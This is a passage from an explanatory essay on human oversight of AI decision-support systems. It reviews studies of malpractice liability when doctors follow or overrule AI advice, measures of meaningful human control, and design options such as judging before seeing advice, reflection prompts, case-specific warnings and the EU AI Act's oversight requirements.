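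Mock jurors were also less likely to fault a radiologist who read the scan twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 study of the same case with 282 participants. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist read it both before and after the AI flagged it. The study cannot separate the effect of reading the scan twice from the effect of first reading it without the AI. As AJMC (2026) notes, it is also unknown whether two readings would help a doctor when the AI misses the abnormality.

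In radiology cases like this one, everyone eventually learns that the AI was right. Treatment cases are less clear-cut, and legal scholars once feared that doctors would face a greater risk of liability if they followed an AI's unusual advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this fear on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new samples recruited in the United States and Germany in 2023 and 2024.

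Participants read about Ella, who has ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and her doctor follows or overrules it. Ella comes to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the averages for 1,202 members of the American public:

| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overruled the AI |
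|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| AI recommended a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Overruling standard advice made the doctor look less reasonable, while following or overruling non-standard advice made no reliable difference. But a doctor who overrules standard advice also gives non-standard care, and comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates these two effects. Those who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 when they followed the AI's advice and 5.03 when they overruled it. Those who gave a non-standard dose scored 5.16 and 4.74. For both doses, doctors scored 0.42 points higher when they followed the AI's advice.

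German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also questioned 248 German doctors. The doctors, too, considered overruling standard advice less reasonable than following it, by 0.72 points, compared with 0.51 points among the German public. Neither group reliably distinguished between following and overruling non-standard advice. All the group averages were above the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not consider overruling the AI unreasonable.

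### Whether the law rewards following

A doctor with good reasons to overrule an AI will often be right, and patients who come to no harm have little reason to sue, so the threat of liability may discourage her from overruling it less than these verdicts suggest. Suppose she disagrees with the AI in 100 cases, and every mistake is equally harmful and leads to a lawsuit. In line with the brain-bleed verdicts, she loses 73 per cent of the lawsuits where she wrongly overruled the AI and 50 per cent of those where she wrongly followed it.

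| Disagreements in which she is right | Lawsuits lost if she always overrules | Lawsuits lost if she always follows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 36 | 25 |
| 55 of 100 | 33 | 28 |
| 60 of 100 | 29 | 30 |
| 70 of 100 | 22 | 35 |

Following the system's advice is legally safer for her unless she is right in at least about 59 of the 100 disagreements. On these assumptions, liability distorts her decision only when her judgement is slightly better than the system's, because deferring is still legally safer then.

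The distortion is larger when one mistake is much more likely than the other to lead to a lawsuit. A radiologist who dismisses a true alarm may leave a patient with brain damage, while one who follows a false alarm may only order another scan. This gives radiologists a legal reason to follow alarms even when they have good grounds to think the alarms are false. Grayson Baird, one of the Brown researchers, told Penn State that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests, and raises healthcare costs for everyone else.

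*Explainability matters* (2025) also concludes that following the machine appears legally safer, but not all doctors expect that to protect them. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a doctor simply trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. The brain-bleed verdicts support this view, since half the jurors sided against a radiologist whom the AI had agreed with.

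None of these experiments varied how good the doctor's reasons were, so they cannot show whether jurors would excuse Dr Parker, who withheld anticoagulants because she knew her patient had bled before. Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who had read the scan twice, so they might also give credit for a careful explanation.

She would need a record of that explanation, but keeping one also carries a risk. One of ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how documenting whether they accepted or rejected AI advice might affect their liability. The worry is reasonable if the record contains only a click on "reject", because a jury would see that Dr Parker had dismissed a warning but not why. The record could be her best defence if she also wrote down the earlier bleeding and the patient's fears.

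## Ways of giving advice that keep the person's judgement at work

Dr Parker can write down her own reasons only if she still has them after reading PE-TER's recommendation. That may depend on when the recommendation appears, what the system shows with it, and whether anything prompts her to think again. To compare these arrangements, researchers need a way to measure how much control she keeps under each one.

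### Measuring control

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, divide meaningful human control into three parts. *Subjective control* is how much in control people feel. *Normative control* is their ability to keep decisions in line with outside rules, such as medical guidelines. *Moral control* is their ability to keep decisions in line with their own values.

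They tried out measures of all three on 21 people with no medical background, who played a hospital doctor during a pandemic. Each round brought 16 patients, but there were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Participants first worked alone, then with three kinds of software in random order. One advised them on patients, one took over some of the patients, and one decided about all the patients using guidelines and values the participant had stated beforehand.

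Participants rated their own control and looked back at four of their decisions. The researchers measured normative control by having an experienced ambulance nurse judge which decisions about each patient would comply with the guidelines. They measured moral control by asking participants whether age, sex, family situation or profession should affect who gets a bed, and checking whether their decisions matched their answers.

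Decisions followed the guidelines most often when people and software shared the patients, and next most often when the software advised. When the software decided everything, compliance was not detectably better than when people worked alone. According to the paper's abstract, people "were able to exercise more control" with advice or shared work, but neither participants' ratings of their own control nor the measure of moral control differed detectably between the arrangements. Van den Bosch and colleagues think their questions were too blunt to bring out people's considered values. They had also told participants to use their own values only where the guidelines gave no answer, which gave participants little opportunity to show those values.

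Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance with guidelines a "weak measure" of control, because a team can comply by coincidence. A more serious problem when software gives advice is that someone who copied every recommendation from a system that followed the guidelines would get a perfect score without controlling anything.

People may also break a guideline for a good reason. A participant might send a very ill but fit patient to the ward to save the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker. The researchers suspect that some participants did this. The choice would have counted as a failure, because the nurse had judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left.

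None of the three measures tests whether a person's decision changes when the facts of the case change. The invented trial with April's covering letter would test this directly. Few of the designs below have been tested this way, so the evidence for them is partly indirect.

### Judging before seeing the advice

In the simplest design, people record their own answer before they see the recommendation, and can then revise it. Researchers often use this procedure to study advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, participants choose an answer and rate their confidence before they see the AI's message. In a workplace, the record would also show when the person and the AI disagreed.

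One reason to expect this to help is *anchoring*, the pull that a number or suggestion has on later judgements. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor either before or after background information, and then made an estimate. The measure was:

anchoring index = |estimate − anchor| ÷ |true value − anchor|

A lower index means a stronger pull toward the anchor. The index averaged 0.51 when the anchor came before the information and 0.68 when it came after. If the anchor were 20 and the true value 100, those averages would mean estimates of about 61 and 74. A recommendation shown at the top of a patient's file could plausibly have the same effect, though these anchors were not AI advice.

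Advice still influences people who can judge for themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared participants' independent estimates in pathology with those they gave with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's. This need not be a mistake, since the average of two equally good estimates is often better than either. But participants gave the advice more weight under time pressure. This may be sensible for someone in a hurry, though it means their own reading of the case counts for less.

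Judging first might also make people less accurate. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had a few seconds to identify objects in traffic images. They either judged first and reconsidered if the AI disagreed, or checked objects that the AI had already marked. The final answer was wrong 32 per cent of the time when people judged first and 20 per cent when the AI went first. One summary table in the paper gives nearly the opposite figures, but the text and the more detailed results show fewer errors when the AI went first.

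The detailed results give some reason to doubt that judging first caused the extra errors. Of the 3,390 answers in the judge-first arrangement, the paper attributes 743 to corrections by the AI, and 574 of those were wrong. That is odd, because the AI by itself was wrong only 11 per cent of the time. Without those 743 answers, the error rate falls to 19 per cent, about the same as in the other arrangement.

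It is more certain that judging first takes extra time. Herbert cannot form a view on 300 applications in an hour, and if the software requires one, he may enter a guess just to see the ranking. His employer could ask him to judge first only for a random sample, which would at least show how often he disagrees with the ranking. People who have committed to an answer may also become stubborn. Few people in Wolff's experiment switched to opposing advice after choosing, which might be because they judged independently or because they were reluctant to back down.

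### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Another design gives people the evidence and leaves the conclusion to them. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) distinguishes transparency (disclosing information) from explainability (clarifying it). A system could be transparent about each patient's chances under each treatment without recommending one, so the doctor would have to make the value judgement herself.

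Some health professionals like this division of labour. For *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) interviewed seven health professionals who had used a similar triage simulation. In one arrangement, the software displayed patients' chances of survival along with its advice. One participant said that the software did the calculating while they "could make the actual moral decision". When a later arrangement left the figures out, five participants missed having them.

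But figures can influence people almost as strongly as a recommendation. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch tool for chronic back pain that shows how likely a patient is to improve with surgery, with a programme of physical and psychological treatment, or with neither. In the paper's illustrative case, the tool estimates that a 40-year-old man has a 28 per cent chance of benefiting from surgery, so the surgeon sends him to the programme. His pain persists until a physiotherapist there suspects spinal stenosis (a narrowing of the spinal canal), a scan confirms it, and an operation relieves his symptoms.

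The figure of 28 per cent may have been accurate, and this man could still have been one of the 28 in every 100 such patients who benefit from surgery. The surgeon needed to find out whether he was. The clues were that his legs hurt after he had walked 500 metres and recovered when he rested, and that he tended to lean forward. According to Haselager and colleagues, the low figure made the surgeon less alert to such symptoms.

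Leaving out the AI's recommendation does not ensure that a person will look closely at the case. It also gives them more work, and someone who combines the evidence badly may make a worse decision than if they had followed a good recommendation.

### Explaining the advice

In van der Waa and colleagues' simulation, the AI's explanations often had very little effect because participants felt too rushed to use them. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Another, supervising software that made all the decisions, said reading one explanation meant missing three patients.

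The participants also misunderstood where the advice came from. They thought it represented what doctors in general would do, so when it contradicted their own view, many took this as a sign that they should change their decision. One remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". Van der Waa and colleagues had based the advice on the choices of ten people who were not experts. The participants were experienced professionals, yet they deferred to this advice while reporting that they had adequate control.

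Seven interviews are too few to show how common this misunderstanding is. One sentence about who supplied the original judgements probably would have corrected it, but a list of the patient features behind each recommendation would not have.

People who do read explanations may become more willing to accept wrong advice. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, for example, doctors gave up correct answers far more often when they thought the model's sources supported its answer. An explanation is most useful if it gives the person something to check. Herbert can check a figure for April's years of experience against her application. If he reads that she is "a weaker overall fit", he has nothing to look up, although the phrase may still persuade him.

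Explanations can also affect which decisions people are willing to leave to a machine. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) asked 72 people to supervise two simulated firefighting robots. Each robot estimated how morally sensitive a decision was, from 0 to 6. One left decisions above 3.5 to the person, and the other left only those above 5. Participants could take back any decision from the robots.

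All participants saw the estimated sensitivity. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the estimate, and a third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The third group took back more decisions than the others. With the more independent robot, they took back more as the decisions became more sensitive. Overall, however, the type of explanation was only weakly linked to what people did.

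The explanations did not detectably raise participants' scores for meaningful human control. This may be partly because of how Verhagen and colleagues calculated the score. They measured five things on a scale from 0 to 1: whether people felt able to manage the task, how well they followed the situation, how well they understood the robot, whether they intervened appropriately, and how responsible they felt. The overall score was the lowest of the five, so an explanation could improve any of the other four without raising it.

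The explanations may have led people to step in at better moments while also making them busier. Among people who saw the consequences, intervention was the lowest-scoring part of control in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 10 and 16 per cent in the other groups. But feeling able to manage the task was the lowest part in 24 per cent, compared with 17 and 16 per cent. Scoring control by its lowest part is still reasonable, because someone who understands everything but has no time to act has little control.

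One robot left 71 per cent of decisions to participants and the other left 19 per cent, but only 53 per cent of participants noticed any difference between the robots. A manager might similarly fail to notice how many decisions the software is effectively making.

Explaining consequences looks promising, but the researchers wrote these explanations by hand for a small simulated world. A real adviser would have to predict the consequences, and whoever chose which ones to show would be making a value judgement. The experiment also shows only that people took back decisions, not that they then decided better.

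### Questioning the person's choice

Haselager and colleagues propose adding a second program, a *reflection machine*, that displays questions about the decision a person is about to make. Unlike most advisers, which supply an answer, this program would give the person reasons to doubt one. The questions could be about the weakest evidence for the chosen option, the strongest evidence for an alternative, or a test not yet done that could change the decision. In the back-pain case, one question for the surgeon might have been what explained the pain in the man's legs.

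A good question is useful because the surgeon has to go back to the patient to answer it, whereas he might simply agree with a second machine's recommendation. If he writes down his answer, he also has something to tell the patient later.

When Haselager and colleagues wrote, a technical prototype of a reflection machine existed, but the version for back pain was still a plan. Their case shows what such a machine might achieve when the first system has misled someone. But questions would also appear when the person was right, and people might take them as hints that they had made a mistake. Suppose a doctor gets 85 of 100 decisions right, and the questions lead her to correct 6 of her 15 errors. If they also lead her to abandon more than 6 of her 85 correct decisions, or about 7 per cent, she will do worse overall. A trial would therefore have to count both the errors corrected and the correct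 decisions abandoned.

Questions also take time, and a doctor who sees one after every decision may learn to click past them. The program could instead show a question only when there is strong evidence against her choice, or when she has accepted a recommendation within seconds. She would then see fewer questions, but she might assume that the program agrees with her whenever it doesn't show one.

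*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes a broader kind of reflection, in which either the person or the software can raise a concern about how the two are working together. Its example is a negotiator who wants a fair deal. The software can calculate several measures of fairness, but the person has to consider whether fairness here means equal shares, shares in proportion to each side's contribution, or shares according to need. If this reflection suggests that the system should change, the person makes the final decision and the system records the reasons.

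Software could also alert Herbert to patterns in his decisions, for example that most of the forty people he rejected had taken time off to raise children. He would then have to decide whether his standards were unfair or the pattern had an innocent explanation. The proposal depends on his employer giving him time to do this and being willing to change the system if he finds it at fault.

### Signalling when to distrust the adviser

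People often cannot check a system's output themselves. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that designers should therefore supply *defeaters*, a philosophical term for information that removes a person's justification for a belief. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the system is unreliable in this case. A *rebutting* defeater is independent evidence that its output is wrong.

Herbert would have an undercutting defeater if a notice beside April's name showed that the ranking did not take her covering letter into account. The notice would give him a reason not to rely on her rank, though it would not show that the rank was wrong. A former employer's account of how well she had run a department would be a rebutting defeater. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest designing such signals by working through the different ways a system can go wrong. They apply the idea to an algorithm that the Dutch tax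 agency used to classify risk.

A general warning that "this system can make mistakes" applies equally to every applicant, so it doesn't help Herbert decide whose application to read. Warnings about specific applicants do help. Suppose the ranking is wrong about 30 of 300 applicants, and a warning appears for 24 of those 30 and for 27 of the other 270. The 51 applications with warnings would then include 24 of the 30 that the ranking got wrong.

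| | Ranking wrong | Ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 | 27 |
| No warning | 6 | 243 |

The ranking is wrong for nearly half of the applications with a warning, but for only about 2 per cent of those without one. If Herbert has an hour and reads only the 51 applications with warnings, he gets about 70 seconds for each instead of 12. That is still not long, but he spends it on the applications where his judgement is most likely to matter.

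He would then miss the six errors that had no warning. He might also trust the ranking more in those cases than if the company had never introduced warnings, much as clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues seemed to read meaning into a missing score. Designers can write warnings only for failures they have thought of. If nobody suspects that the software is biased against Black women, no warning will appear beside April's name. A second system could provide independent evidence, but not if its developers trained it on the same biased decisions.

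This design seems to suit Herbert best of those considered here, because it asks for his attention only in some cases. Judging first seems better suited to Dr Parker, who sees fewer patients and has the training to form her own view. A hospital could also combine the two by recording her judgement first, then showing PE-TER's recommendation with a note that it did not account for her patient's fears.

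### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, be able to interpret a system's output, remain aware of automation bias, and overrule the system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

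Making people aware of automation bias is much easier than preventing it. A user could read a warning about it in the supplier's manual and still approve whatever the software recommends. Haselager and colleagues doubt that people can supervise a system consistently over long periods, because attention naturally comes and goes. They also point out that the European rules do not explicitly consider how people make decisions.

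It is therefore easier to comply with the duty formally than to make oversight effective. A more demanding reading would require evidence that overseers can use the powers the law gives them. An employer could get this evidence by running the trial with invented applications suggested earlier. If managers caught hardly any of the misleading ranks, the employer would have to change their workload or the way the software presents its advice, even if the managers understood automation bias well.
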